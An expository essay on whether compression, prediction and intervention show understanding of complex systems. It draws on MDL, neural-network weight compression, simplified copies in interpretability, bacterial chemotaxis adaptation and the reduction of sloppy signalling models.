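# Compression, prediction and intervention as tests of understanding in systems biology, connectomics and neural network interpretability

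## Three tests of whether a system is understood

Systems biology, connectomics and mechanistic interpretability explain complicated systems by recording their parts and how those parts interact. Systems biology does this for the chemistry of living cells, connectomics for nervous systems, and mechanistic interpretability for neural networks, the trained programs behind most current artificial intelligence. Such a detailed record is a mechanistic map. Some of these maps have grown far too large for anyone to hold in mind, and each field has had to ask whether having the map means understanding the system.

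In systems biology, the map is usually a reaction network. For example, a model of how a growth factor outside a cell activates the protein ERK inside it lists the proteins involved, the reactions in which they bind and alter one another, and the rate of each reaction. In connectomics, the map is a connectome, which shows all the neurons in a nervous system, or a piece of one, and the synapses between them. The best known is that of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Biologists traced its 302 neurons through electron microscope images and published the wiring diagram in 1986. In interpretability, the map is often a graph of what happens inside a language model, a network that writes text by predicting the next word. The graph might show that internal activity representing "Texas" and "capital" feeds into activity representing "Austin".

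### Inside a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Each unit in a layer multiplies the outputs of units in the previous layer by weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the unit's activation. Activations change with the input, but the weights stay fixed after training. Training starts with random weights, then repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

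Anyone who has a neural network also has its most detailed map, the full list of its weights, whereas biologists spend years getting theirs. But that list is almost useless to a human reader. Looking at one unit at a time helps less than early researchers hoped, because single units often respond to several unrelated things. Much current work instead looks for features, which are patterns of activity across many units, or directions in the network's internal activity, that respond to a recognisable property of the input.

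Researchers can also pause a neural network partway through its computation and change any number in it. They can ablate a part, which means removing or silencing it, typically by setting its activations to zero or to their average, and see what the network can no longer do. In patching, they run the network twice, copy a part's activations from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes to match the run they copied from. If the prompts ask for the capitals of France and Japan, and the copy turns "Paris" into "Tokyo", then the copied activations carried information about the country. Researchers can also steer a network by adding a chosen direction to its activations as it runs, to push the output a particular way. Biologists have rougher versions of these interventions, such as deleting a gene, killing a neuron with a laser, or switching one on with light.

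### Length, prediction and intervention

Investigators can judge how good an account of a system is in at least three ways. They can check whether it is shorter than what it explains, whether it predicts observations that weren't used to build it, and whether it predicts what happens when someone changes a part of the system.

Length needs the most explanation. The description length of an account is the number of bits it takes to state the account in an agreed language. Jorma Rissanen turned this into a method for choosing between explanations in 1978, according to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), under the name minimum description length, or MDL. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the simple two-part version. Of all the candidate accounts, prefer the one with the smallest value of

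L(account) + L(data given account)

where L is a length in bits. The first term is the cost of stating the account. The second is the cost of stating everything the account leaves open or gets wrong, so that someone holding both parts could rebuild the data exactly. If the account assigns probabilities, an observation costs minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it received: one bit for an outcome given a chance of a half, ten bits for an outcome given one chance in 1,024.

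Adding modulo 113 means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the result is 113 or more. The full table of these sums has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Each entry is one of 113 numbers and takes about 6.8 bits, so the whole table takes roughly 87,000 bits. Someone who notices that the order of the two numbers makes no difference can drop nearly half the entries and store about 44,000 bits. Someone who notices that each row is the previous row shifted by one place needs only the first row, about 770 bits, and a short instruction. The rule "add modulo 113" takes a few dozen bits and reproduces every entry exactly.

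Now suppose the rule were wrong on 1% of entries, about 128 of them. Listing the position of each wrong entry (13.6 bits, since there are 12,769 to choose from) and its correct value (another 6.8 bits) would take about 2,600 bits. The rule and its corrections together are still only 3% as long as the table, so they remain a very good account by the MDL standard, though the corrections make up nearly all of their length.

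These figures depend on the language. "A few dozen bits" assumes one in which addition and remainders are already available; a language that could only list entries could not state the rule at all. The 2,600 can also be reduced to about 1,900 by a code that exploits the fact that the order of the faulty positions carries no information. Grünwald describes a theorem that limits this dependence. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest programs that print a given set of data differ in length by no more than a constant, however long the data. The constant is negligible for large data sets but can decide the outcome for small ones. No program can find the shortest description of every data set, so a measured length shows only that a description at least that short exists.

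The number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, in a model is a poor measure of its complexity. Grünwald cites an experiment by Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt on two formulas from psychophysics, Fechner's and Stevens', that relate the intensity of a stimulus to how strong it seems, such as the intensity of a light to how bright it looks. Both have two free parameters. The experimenters generated samples of four points from Fechner's formula and fitted both formulas to each sample. Stevens' formula fitted better 67% of the time, even though the data came from Fechner's. Stevens' formula can fit more patterns, and refined versions of MDL penalize it for that.

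Compression and prediction are related because an account that shortens the data captures some regularity in them, and regularities tend to persist. A curve with enough coefficients will pass through every point on a graph, but it takes about as many bits to describe as the points themselves and usually predicts the next point badly. The predictive test holds back some observations to check directly whether the regularity extends to them. If a third of the modulo-113 table is hidden, the rule fills it in perfectly, while a memorised list of the other entries is no help.

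The flawed rule would get about 99% of the hidden entries right if its errors were scattered. If they all fell in one row instead, so that the rule failed on every sum beginning with 57, the corrections would take less than 800 bits, because they would need to name the row only once. The account would be shorter, and so better by that measure, and its score on randomly hidden entries would barely change. But without the corrections, the rule would be worthless to someone who needs only sums beginning with 57. How good an account has to be, and where, depends on its context of use, meaning the specific decision someone will rely on it for.

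Neither the compression test nor the prediction test examines the inside of the system. A falling barometer is a short and fairly dependable guide to coming rain, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause any. An intervention test would expose the difference, because researchers change a part of the system and check whether the result matches the account's prediction. Silencing a neuron and finding that the animal stops turning left is a discovery, but it tests an account only if the account already implied that this neuron, and not its neighbour, would have that effect. The rule "add modulo 113" gives the right outputs for a small network that has learned modular addition, but it doesn't predict what changing a part of the network would do. The network computes its outputs through a Fourier transform, a way of working with waves that, as Sharkey and colleagues note, researchers recognised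 only in retrospect. Interpretability researchers would say the rule lacks faithfulness, meaning that it matches the network's outputs but not its internal computation.

### Compression as a theory of understanding

Some philosophers go further than treating a short account as a good sign. In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld (2019) argues that to understand something is to hold information about it in compressed form, as a small kernel plus the ability to unpack it. On this view, one person understands a thing better than another, in a given context, to the extent that the first can generate more of the useful information about it from an accurate and shorter starting point. Wilkenfeld uses two-part minimum description length (MDL) to measure shortness.

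The guiding example is a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire soundness proof (a proof that a system of logic never leads from truths to falsehoods) to save time in an exam. If he had forgotten even a trivial step, he would not have been able to continue. A logician remembers the strategy of the proof and the rules of the system, and works out the rest from them.

On this view, the compressed information can be about almost anything, including an event, a painting, a theory or a person. But understanding is a state of persons, so compression counts towards it only if a person could actually unpack it. A computer might store a proof by exploiting repeated strings of symbols, but this does not normally help people understand the proof, because they do not reconstruct proofs that way. Similarly, a scientist does not understand much just by knowing which button starts a program that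 issues predictions, even if the program is a very large simulation. Context determines which information is useful. For example, being able to recite the fonts in a logic textbook does not make someone a better logician. *Compressing Graphs* (Morales Carbonell, 2023) adapts the idea to content in the form of a graph, which is also the form of most mechanistic maps.

The account is attractive, but it has gaps that matter for decisions about trust. It ranks people but sets no threshold, so we can use it to judge who understands a cell better, but not who understands it well enough. It does not require knowledge of causes, so someone could satisfy it and still fail an intervention test. Wilkenfeld requires accuracy but allows that this requirement could be dropped. A footnote about fitting a curve to 22 data points also contains an awkward concession. If those points are all one wants to understand,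 a tenth-degree polynomial gives more understanding than a quadratic with a list of its exact errors. The quadratic gives more understanding only when the points have to be understood as part of a wider world. Which curve gives more understanding therefore depends a good deal on the choice of data.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, accept that understanding and compression are linked but deny that they are the same. Kepler compressed Tycho Brahe's planetary observations into three laws. A stenographer could also have compressed them by rewriting the catalogue in shorthand, but would have learned nothing about the planets, because shorthand exploits patterns in the notation. For Queloz and Beckmann, understanding consists in having a mental model of how the parts of a domain fit together, and compression is the "shadow" that such a model casts. Their version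 of the two-part formula therefore requires short descriptions of *future* data. Since nobody has those data yet, people use past data instead and risk relying on superficial correlations.

### Views that put accuracy first

Other philosophers start from whether the account is correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Kareem Khalifa holds that to understand something is to know a correct explanation of it. *Towards Ideal Understanding* (Hubert and Malfatti, 2023) sets more conditions for understanding a phenomenon ideally, and brevity is not one of them. The person must understand the phenomenon through a theory that represents it accurately enough, be able to use the theory and extract enough truths from it, have good grounds for endorsing it, and be able to fit it in with their other beliefs.

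Hubert and Malfatti treat successful prediction and intervention as evidence that justifies endorsing a theory. They would therefore not credit a scientist with understanding the spread of COVID-19 if measures meant to slow the virus ended up speeding it. To show that new predictions are not part of understanding itself, they imagine a physical theory with 23 fundamental constants and a successor that makes exactly the same predictions with three. They say the successor would clearly give better understanding. That seems right, and it is a surprisingly good argument for the length test from their side of the debate, because the successor improves on the first theory by being shorter.

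Putting accuracy first raises a practical problem, because nobody can compare a theory of a cell directly with the cell. Investigators find out whether a theory is accurate by using it to make predictions and choose interventions. Someone who cares only about accuracy therefore still needs these two tests, and still wants to know how much passing them proves.

Interpretability researchers have not agreed on what counts as understanding. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. An account can therefore qualify through prediction alone or control alone, and the definition does not mention its length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) argues for restoring simplicity as a standard but acknowledges that how to measure it is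 an open question. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists the lack of accepted metrics for faithfulness, completeness and usefulness among the field's main problems.

Queloz and Beckmann think the concept of understanding exists because people need to know whom to rely on and seldom have a long enough track record to judge by, so they test for understanding instead. A regulator deciding whether a simulation may replace an animal experiment is in much the same position, and so is a company deciding whether to release an AI system. Each has an account of some system, a limited record of that account's successes, and a decision to make about cases nobody has seen. Which of the three tests, or which combination of them, would justify saying that they understand the system well enough to rely on the account for that decision?

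## Short descriptions that explain little: zipped weights, training code and simplified copies

The forum user jake_mendel objected to the idea that understanding is compression because it implies that anyone could gain some understanding of a neural network by zipping its weights. A ZIP program probably shrinks the weights more than any current interpretability technique could, yet having the ZIP file doesn't feel like understanding the network at all. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel relayed this objection in the LessWrong post *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes*.

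### What a ZIP program finds in the weights

One reply was that ZIP saves space for "kinda boring reasons" to do with how computers store numbers. A weight is stored much like a number in scientific notation, with a sign, an exponent that sets its rough size, and a fraction that fixes its exact value. BF16, a popular 16-bit format, uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. Eight bits allow 256 exponents, enough for numbers from about 10⁻³⁸ to 10³⁸, but trained weights cover little of that range. In the language models that Hershcovitch, Wood and colleagues examined in *ZipNN* (2024), only about 40 exponents occurred, and the 12 most common covered almost 99.9% of the weights.

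A code that gives the common exponents short labels can store an exponent in about 2.6 bits on average instead of eight. The sign and the fraction barely shrink, so a 16-bit weight ends up at roughly 11 bits. In *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025) used such a code to cut the language model Llama-3.1-405B from 812 to 551 gigabytes without changing any bit of its output. Some popular networks shrink by more than half, but only because someone rounded their weights after training, which left many bits at zero.

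A commenter on the post suggested a test of the boring explanation: compress some trained weights and the same quantity of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, then compare the results. Figures in *LCT*, by Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), provide that comparison. Random numbers from a standard bell curve, stored in BF16, have exponents that carry 2.545 bits of information each. The figure is 2.58 to 2.70 bits for the trained weights of the language model Nemotron-H-8B, and *ZipServ* (2026) gives 2.57 to 2.74 for models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. By this measure, trained weights are slightly harder to compress than the random numbers. Hershcovitch and colleagues also shuffled a model's weights into random order, which would wreck the model, and the exponents compressed as well as before, to within 0.05%. We therefore learn nothing about how the network works from how well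 this method compresses it.

ZIP also misses regularities that do matter. Another reply gives the example of a network containing a 2×2 matrix with the rows (0.587785, −0.809017) and (0.809017, 0.587785). Multiplying a point's coordinates by this matrix rotates the point 54 degrees around the origin. (The reply gives the angle as 36 degrees, but 0.587785 is the cosine of 54.) At 32 bits per entry the matrix takes 128 bits, and storing each repeated number only once, with a record of the minus sign, saves about half of them. Storing the angle in whole degrees takes nine bits, plus a note that the matrix is a rotation.

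Knowing the angle also makes it easier to answer questions that are hard to answer from the decimals. Applying the matrix twice turns a point by 108 degrees. Applying it 20 times turns the point by 1,080 degrees, or three full turns, so every point ends up where it started. Finding the angle requires treating the four numbers as an operation on points, and a ZIP program treats them only as a string of bytes.

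### Answering one question without unpacking the rest

Gietelink Oldenziel proposes that a useful description should let someone answer a question about one part of the network by reading a small part of the description. ZIP files don't allow this because they replace repeated strings with pointers to earlier occurrences, so reading one passage requires first decompressing what came before it. Gietelink Oldenziel's model for the missing property is locally decodable codes, which computer scientists developed to protect data against errors.

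A locally decodable code turns a message of n bits into a longer codeword. A decoder can then recover any bit of the message, with good odds, by reading a small, fixed number of bits from the codeword, even if some fixed fraction of the codeword is corrupt. One classic code records, for every subset of the message bits, whether it contains an odd or even number of 1s. To recover the seventh bit, the decoder looks up the entry for a random subset and the entry for the same subset with the seventh bit added or removed. The seventh bit is 1 exactly when the two entries differ. If errors are rare, they will seldom affect either entry. But n bits have 2ⁿ subsets, so a 10-bit message needs a codeword of 1,024 bits and a 100-bit message needs one of more than 10³⁰ bits.

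*Exponential Lower Bound for 2-Query Locally Decodable Codes via a Quantum Argument* proves that with two look-ups, the codeword must grow exponentially with the message. With three, it can be shorter if the code only has to recover the message. A commenter says that three look-ups also require exponential growth, citing Quanta Magazine's *‘Magical’ Error Correction Scheme Proved Inherently Inefficient* (2024). But the theorem in that article, which Kothari and Manohar proved in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linear 3-Query Locally Correctable Codes* (2023), covers a stricter kind of code that can repair its own redundant bits as well as the message. According to *Exponential Lower Bounds for 2-query Relaxed Locally Decodable Codes* (2026), the best known codes with a fixed number of look-ups still outgrow every polynomial in n.

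Gietelink Oldenziel wonders whether this trade-off between length and access reflects a limit on understanding. It probably doesn't, because the trade-off is so severe only when the encoding has to survive errors, and an explanation of a network doesn't need to stay readable after someone has corrupted a tenth of it. Without that requirement, a short file can still allow local access. Makhdoumi, Huang and colleagues (2013), in *On Locally Decodable Source Coding*, showed that a long random sequence of n symbols can be compressed almost to its theoretical minimum while a reader recovers any one symbol from about log n bits of the file. (If the reader can use only two bits to recover each symbol, no compression is possible.) In later work, which Chandar, Tchamkerten and Vatedka review in *Compression with Privacy-Preserving Random Access* (2025), the number of bits to read depends on how close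 to the minimum the file has to be, but not on the length of the sequence.

This avoids the proposal's drawback but makes it less useful as a test of understanding, since a compressed file of weights can also allow local access. In *ZipServ*, a narrow window of neighbouring exponents covers 97.1% of weights on average, so the exponents can be stored as fixed-length offsets and still come close to the minimum size. Fixed-length entries make it easy to look up any chosen weight, but someone could do so without learning anything about how the network works.

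Another commenter raised what seems to me the better objection, asking why the boundaries between an explanation's parts should follow those of the original file. People rarely want to know the value of a single weight. They might want to know whether a network that screens loan applications relies on the applicant's postcode, and the answer may depend on thousands of weights in different layers. Similarly, nobody would find the Fourier transform in the modular-addition network by reading its weights one at a time. One suggestion from the comments is to ask for "compositional" compression, in which the parts have clear interfaces and a person can reason about one without unpacking the others.

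### The script that trained the network

Lillicrap and Kording pointed out in 2019 that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network's millions of weights contain what it has learned about many kinds of object, but the code is far easier to understand than the weights. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that the rules by which brains develop and learn may likewise be much easier to understand than the resulting connections and neural responses, and that neuroscience would benefit from studying learning and development more.

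Short scripts can now produce language models too. Karpathy (2026), in *microgpt.py*, trains and runs a small GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, in one file of plain Python. Karpathy's larger project, which Willison describes in *nanochat*, uses about 8,000 lines of code to produce a model that can hold a conversation. Training takes roughly four hours on a rented machine and costs about $100.

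However, rebuilding the same weights takes the training data and the random numbers used in training as well as the script, and the data are often much larger than the weights. By the MDL standard, the data and random numbers count towards the description's length unless the reader already has them. This is harder to apply to brains, because nobody has a record of everything a particular brain learned from.

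AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, avoids this difficulty. It used no human games, so its weights come almost entirely from the rules of the game and the learning algorithm, both of which are simple to describe. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that standard information theory therefore seems to imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, although it plays at a superhuman level. The standard theory assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, who could work out everything that follows from the rules. A reader with limited computing power has to rerun the training, which produces a second copy of the network but doesn't explain how it works.

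Comments on Gietelink Oldenziel's post make the same objection to treating the script as an explanation of the network's behaviour. One compares the script to a differential equation, which may fit on a single line but has to be worked through step by step to find out where the system goes. Wilkenfeld's theory also rules out the script as an explanation of that behaviour, because nobody could unpack the script in their head.

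A longer description is sometimes more useful. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on or off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. Someone with unlimited computing power needs only this rule, but Finzi and colleagues argue that everyone else does better by also learning the objects that emerge from it, such as gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid. They propose a measure of this learnable structure called epiplexity. It is roughly the length of the model that gives the shortest total description of the data, among models that run within a fixed limit on computation.

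The training script can still be useful. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, recommend asking exactly what a model is supposed to explain, and note that a model can capture how learning works without accurately describing neural activity. A learning rule could be a good answer for a biologist who asks why so many neurons in the visual system respond to edges. But an engineer who asks whether a particular network will miss a pedestrian at night can do little with the script except train another network and test that one instead.

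### Copies that match until the data change

Interpretability researchers often study a simplified copy of a network, which they make by keeping only the few directions in which its activity varies most or by sorting the activity into clusters. Such a copy can be much easier to use than a ZIP file or a training script. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether simplified copies still behave like the original on unfamiliar inputs.

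They trained small language models on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The task was to predict the next closing bracket when its opening bracket was at least 10 positions back. The models got every answer right on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training, were nearly perfect on unfamiliar patterns, and were about 75% accurate when the nesting went deeper than in training.

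Each model had two layers, and the second contained an attention head, the component that lets a model use information from earlier positions in a text. The head computes a list of numbers called a key for each earlier position and another, called a query, for the current one. It draws mostly on the positions whose keys best match the query. In the bracket models, the first layer computed how deeply each position was nested, and the second used these depths to find the most recent unclosed bracket.

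Friedman and colleagues simplified the keys and queries of this second layer. In one version, they kept only the directions in which the keys and queries varied most across 1,000 training strings. With only four directions left, the copy matched the original's predictions almost 100% of the time on familiar patterns but diverged considerably on unfamiliar ones, where the original stayed nearly perfect. Replacing each key and query with the centre of its cluster produced a similar gap. The simplified versions seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the original needed for new cases.

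Another simplification, which made the head draw only on the single best-matching position, failed in the opposite direction. This copy tracked the original well except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate, so anyone using it to predict the original's failures would have missed some of them.

The second task, predicting the next character in Java code, was closer to everyday use. Friedman and colleagues trained somewhat larger models for it, then simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified copies agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was clearest for a head that seems to help the model repeat words from earlier in the code. Cutting this head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages, counting only characters that the original predicted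 correctly. Java code with deeper nesting produced no visible gap, perhaps because the surrounding code gives other clues to which bracket comes next.

The models were small, and the size of the gap depended heavily on the task. Still, a copy could pass a predictive test on held-out strings of a familiar kind and fail on another kind that the original handled well. Fitting the copy to more varied data might close part of the gap, but the directions in which activity varies most are not necessarily the ones that matter most. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. Keeping two directions was enough to identify the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance with fewer than four.

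Neuroscientists have had the same problem. For a long time they studied the retina by showing it simple bars and grids. When they later used more natural images, they found, among other things, neurons that respond only when an object moves differently from its background. Friedman and colleagues note that simple stimuli could never have shown what those neurons do.

A short description of a network is therefore useful only if getting an answer from it takes much less work than running or retraining the network. It should also divide into parts that correspond to questions people ask, and it has to hold for inputs unlike the ones that suggested it. Meeting these conditions can make the description longer. A description of Life that includes gliders is longer than the rules alone, and the bracket models need more than four directions for new patterns. The rotation matrix is an unusually lucky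 case, because its nine-bit angle is enough to work out where any point will go.

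## Cell signalling: reducing a large reaction model to a few quantities

Biologists can describe a few circuits in living cells almost as briefly as they could describe a rotation. One such circuit steers the bacterium *Escherichia coli* towards food, a behaviour called chemotaxis. The bacterium swims straight for about a second, tumbles for about a tenth of a second, and sets off again in a random direction. It is too small to compare the amount of food at two places at once, so it compares the current amount with the amount a short time ago. When the concentration of an attractant (a substance it swims towards, such as the amino acid aspartate) is rising, the bacterium tumbles less often, so it travels further towards the attractant than away from it.

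For the comparison to work, the bacterium must adapt to whatever concentration surrounds it. If someone adds attractant to the water and leaves it there, tumbling immediately becomes rare, then recovers over several minutes. Adaptation is exact if tumbling returns to its earlier rate no matter how much attractant was added.

### Why the activity returns to the same level

Receptors on the bacterium's surface belong to protein complexes that, when active, send a signal to tumble. Call their total activity A. Attractant lowers A quickly. Methylation, the attachment of small chemical tags to the receptors, raises A more slowly. An enzyme called CheR adds the tags and another, CheB, removes them. Suppose the amount of methylation, m, changes at the rate

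dm/dt = k(A₀ − A)

where k and A₀ are constants. While A is below A₀, methylation builds up and pushes A upwards. While A is above A₀, methylation declines and A falls. The system can come to rest only when A equals A₀. The amount of attractant does not appear in the equation, so the resting activity cannot depend on it.

In the simplest version, A = m − s, where s is the strength of the stimulus. If s jumps by 5 units, A drops by 5, and m then climbs until it has risen by exactly 5. After time t, the gap between A and A₀ is 5e^(−kt). Doubling k halves the recovery time but does not change where A ends up. Engineers call this integral feedback, because m depends on the running total, or integral, of past gaps. A correction that was only proportional to the present gap would leave A permanently below A₀ after such a jump. If the correction were four times the gap, for example, A would settle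 1 unit short. Yi, Huang and colleagues, in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, attribute the bacterium's adaptation to integral feedback.

Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, had already worked out how ordinary chemical reactions could produce the effect. They assumed that CheR always works at its top speed, V_R, because it has more receptors than it can handle, and that CheB removes tags only from active receptors. Then

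dm/dt = V_R − V_B × A/(K + A)

where V_B is the top speed of CheB and K is a constant. The two rates balance only at A₀ = K × V_R/(V_B − V_R), provided that V_R is smaller than V_B. Again the stimulus is absent. The amounts of the two enzymes do matter, because they set V_R and V_B. A bacterium with extra CheR should therefore tumble more often at rest, yet still return to that higher rate after every stimulus.

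Earlier models had achieved exact adaptation only with carefully chosen parameter values. Barkai and Leibler tested their alternative on a fuller model of the circuit, with nine rate constants and three protein concentrations. They simulated thousands of altered versions. When they randomly doubled or halved every parameter, more than 80% of the versions still came within 15% of exact adaptation. The time needed to adapt varied widely. They suggested checking both results by changing the amounts of the proteins in real bacteria.

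### Changing the amount of one protein

Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999), in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis*, did so. They engineered bacteria so that a chemical in the growth medium controlled how much CheR the cells made, then filmed them before and after adding a saturating dose of attractant. An online textbook chapter, Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, gives values read off their graphs. From the lowest level of CheR to the highest, the time to adapt fell from about 22 minutes to one minute, and the resting rate of tumbling rose from 0.19 to 0.65 tumbles per second. The precision of adaptation, which is 1 when tumbling returns exactly to its earlier rate, stayed between 0.82 and 1.16 and showed no steady trend. (The chapter describes the range of CheR levels as about a hundredfold, but its plotted values cover only about fifteenfold.)

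Integral feedback passes all three tests. A one-line equation replaces a model with at least a dozen parameters. The prediction appeared two years before the experiment. The experiment was also an intervention, and researchers had correctly predicted which properties it would change and which one it would not. A fine-tuned circuit would have stopped adapting exactly once CheR moved away from the right level, so the result is strong evidence against the older explanation.

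The equation also suggests that adaptation should fail once m can rise no further, since each receptor has only four or five places for a tag. Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014), in *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, measured responses to a range of attractants and found that adaptation became less precise as the stimulus grew stronger, most likely because the receptors were running out of free places. The high precision seen earlier with aspartate was an exception. In the 2014 paper's simulations, bacteria whose precision had dropped to about 60% still swam towards food almost as fast as before but gathered less tightly around the richest spot. *Phenotypic diversity and temporal variability in a bacterial signaling network* also reports that, after a saturating stimulus, the standard deviation of precision across cells was 40% of the mean. Adaptation is therefore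 "exact" only as an average over many cells under moderate stimulation.

### Parameters that hardly matter

Barkai and Leibler could simplify chemotaxis because they spotted the right mechanism, but most signalling models have dozens of parameters and no obvious simplification. In 2004, Brown and colleagues published a much-studied model of how two growth factors, EGF and NGF, activate the protein ERK in rat cells. They fitted the 48 unknown parameters of this model, known as the EGFR model after the receptor for EGF, to 63 data points. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) recount in *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* that the fit left every parameter uncertain by a factor of at least 50, and some by a factor of a million. Yet the model matched the data and correctly predicted the results of new experiments.

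Physicists call such models sloppy. A few combinations of parameters control nearly everything the model predicts, and the others can vary enormously without much effect. The tool for finding the important combinations is the Fisher information matrix. For predictions y₁, y₂ and so on, with measurement errors σ₁, σ₂ and so on, its entry for parameters θ_j and θ_k is

g_jk = Σ_i (1/σ_i²) × (∂y_i/∂θ_j) × (∂y_i/∂θ_k)

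Each derivative is the rate at which a prediction changes with one parameter. The matrix gives the total squared shift in the predictions, measured in error bars, for any combination of small changes in the parameters. Each eigenvector is a mixture of parameters, and its eigenvalue is the squared shift from moving one unit along it. Mixtures with large eigenvalues are called stiff, and those with small eigenvalues are called sloppy.

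The sum of two decaying exponentials shows how this works:

y(t) = e^(−θ₁t) + e^(−θ₂t)

It could describe the radiation from a mixture of two radioactive substances with decay rates θ₁ and θ₂. Suppose the true rates are 0.9 and 1.1, and an experimenter measures y at times 0.5, 1 and 2 with an error of 0.01 each time. The two eigenvalues of the matrix then differ by a factor of about 340. The measurements determine the average of the two rates to within about 0.02, but the difference between them only to within about 0.33, because raising one rate and lowering the other nearly cancels out in the sum. Since the true difference is 0.2, the experimenter couldn't tell whether the rates differ. If both rates were 1, none of the three predictions would change by more than about half the measurement error.

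Larger models have the same problem in many dimensions. The eigenvalues of the EGFR model span more than 16 orders of magnitude. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) reports the same pattern in 17 models from systems biology and in examples from several other sciences. The eigenvalues tend to be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so no natural gap separates the parameters that matter from those that don't. A new prediction can still be accurate if it depends on the same stiff combinations as the fitted data.

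Changing the units of one rate changes the eigenvalues but not the model's predictions. Researchers therefore usually work with logarithms of the parameters, so that equal proportional changes in different parameters count as equal in size.

Sloppiness also affects the length test, because a code for the model has to specify each combination of parameters only as precisely as the predictions require. A stiff combination may need several digits, while a very sloppy one can be rounded heavily or dropped. The count of 48 parameters therefore overstates how much information the EGFR model needs to reproduce its data.

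### Following a model to its edge

Fixing the sloppy parameters at plausible values would leave fewer numbers to fit, but the equations would be as complicated as before. Simplifying the equations takes a different idea, which the two exponentials again illustrate. *Information geometry for multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) treats the predictions at three times as the coordinates of a point in space. As the two decay rates vary over all their possible values, the point traces out a curved sheet called the model manifold. On one edge of the sheet, the two rates are equal and the model becomes 2e^(−θt). On another, one rate is infinite and only e^(−θt) remains. Each edge is a simpler model with one fewer parameter. If the sheet is narrow, every point on it lies close to an edge, so the simpler model is a good substitute.

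Transtrum and Qiu (2016), in *Bridging Mechanistic and Phenomenological Models of Complex Biological Systems*, use this picture to shrink models of reaction networks. The user begins with a detailed model, a rough estimate of its parameters, and a list of predictions to preserve, each with a tolerance. Transtrum and Qiu call these predictions the quantities of interest. The manifold boundary approximation method then repeats four steps:

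1. Compute the Fisher information matrix for the quantities of interest and find the sloppiest combination of parameters.
2. Change the parameters along that combination, following the manifold's nearest equivalent of a straight line, until the smallest eigenvalue approaches zero. This marks an edge.
3. See which parameters are heading for zero or infinity there, and work out by algebra what the equations become in that limit. The result has one parameter fewer.
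4. Adjust the remaining parameters so that the new model's predictions match the old one's as closely as possible.

Transtrum and Qiu first tried it on a reaction that appears all over biochemistry. An enzyme binds a molecule, called the substrate, to form a complex. The complex either falls apart again or releases a finished product. Three rates govern this: one for binding, one for unbinding and one for making the product. They asked the method to preserve the amount of product at three times. From one starting point, the path led to an edge where binding and unbinding are both infinitely fast but keep a fixed ratio K. In that limit, the product forms at the rate

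k × E × S/(K + S)

where k is the rate at which a complex makes product, E is the total amount of enzyme and S the amount of substrate. This is the formula that Michaelis and Menten derived in 1913 by assuming that binding had reached equilibrium. From a different starting point, the path led to an edge where unbinding never happens, which is an approximation that Van Slyke and Cullen proposed a year later. Biochemists needed insight to find these shortcuts, whereas the method locates them by calculation and leaves only the algebra to the user.

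Similarly, *The adaptation property in non-equilibrium chemical systems* describes a linear version of the classic chemotaxis model that is a limit of fuller reaction networks as certain parameters or concentrations tend to zero or infinity.

Because a model's manifold usually has several edges, the model can usually be reduced in more than one way. *Manifold boundaries give "gray-box" approximations of complex models* (Transtrum, 2016) gives an example of a two-parameter model that can be reduced to one parameter in two quite different ways. In Transtrum's experience with larger models, the choice at each step mostly affects the order in which parameters disappear, and the final model is much the same.

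The path to an edge can also go astray where the manifold curves sharply. This happened twice when Transtrum and Qiu reduced the EGFR model, and they had to guide the method by hand. They estimate that the method could handle several hundred parameters, far fewer than a whole-cell model has.

### From 48 parameters to one

Transtrum and Qiu applied the method to the EGFR model several times, requiring it to preserve less each time. EGF makes ERK activity rise and then fall back, another case of adaptation, whereas NGF keeps ERK active. This difference helps determine what type of cell develops, so ERK is the output biologists care about most.

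| What the model has to reproduce | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Original model, before reduction | 48 |
| Every protein in the model, under the original experimental conditions | 18 |
| Only the proteins measured in the original experiments | 12 |
| Only ERK's response to EGF and NGF | 6 |
| Only ERK's response to EGF | 4 |

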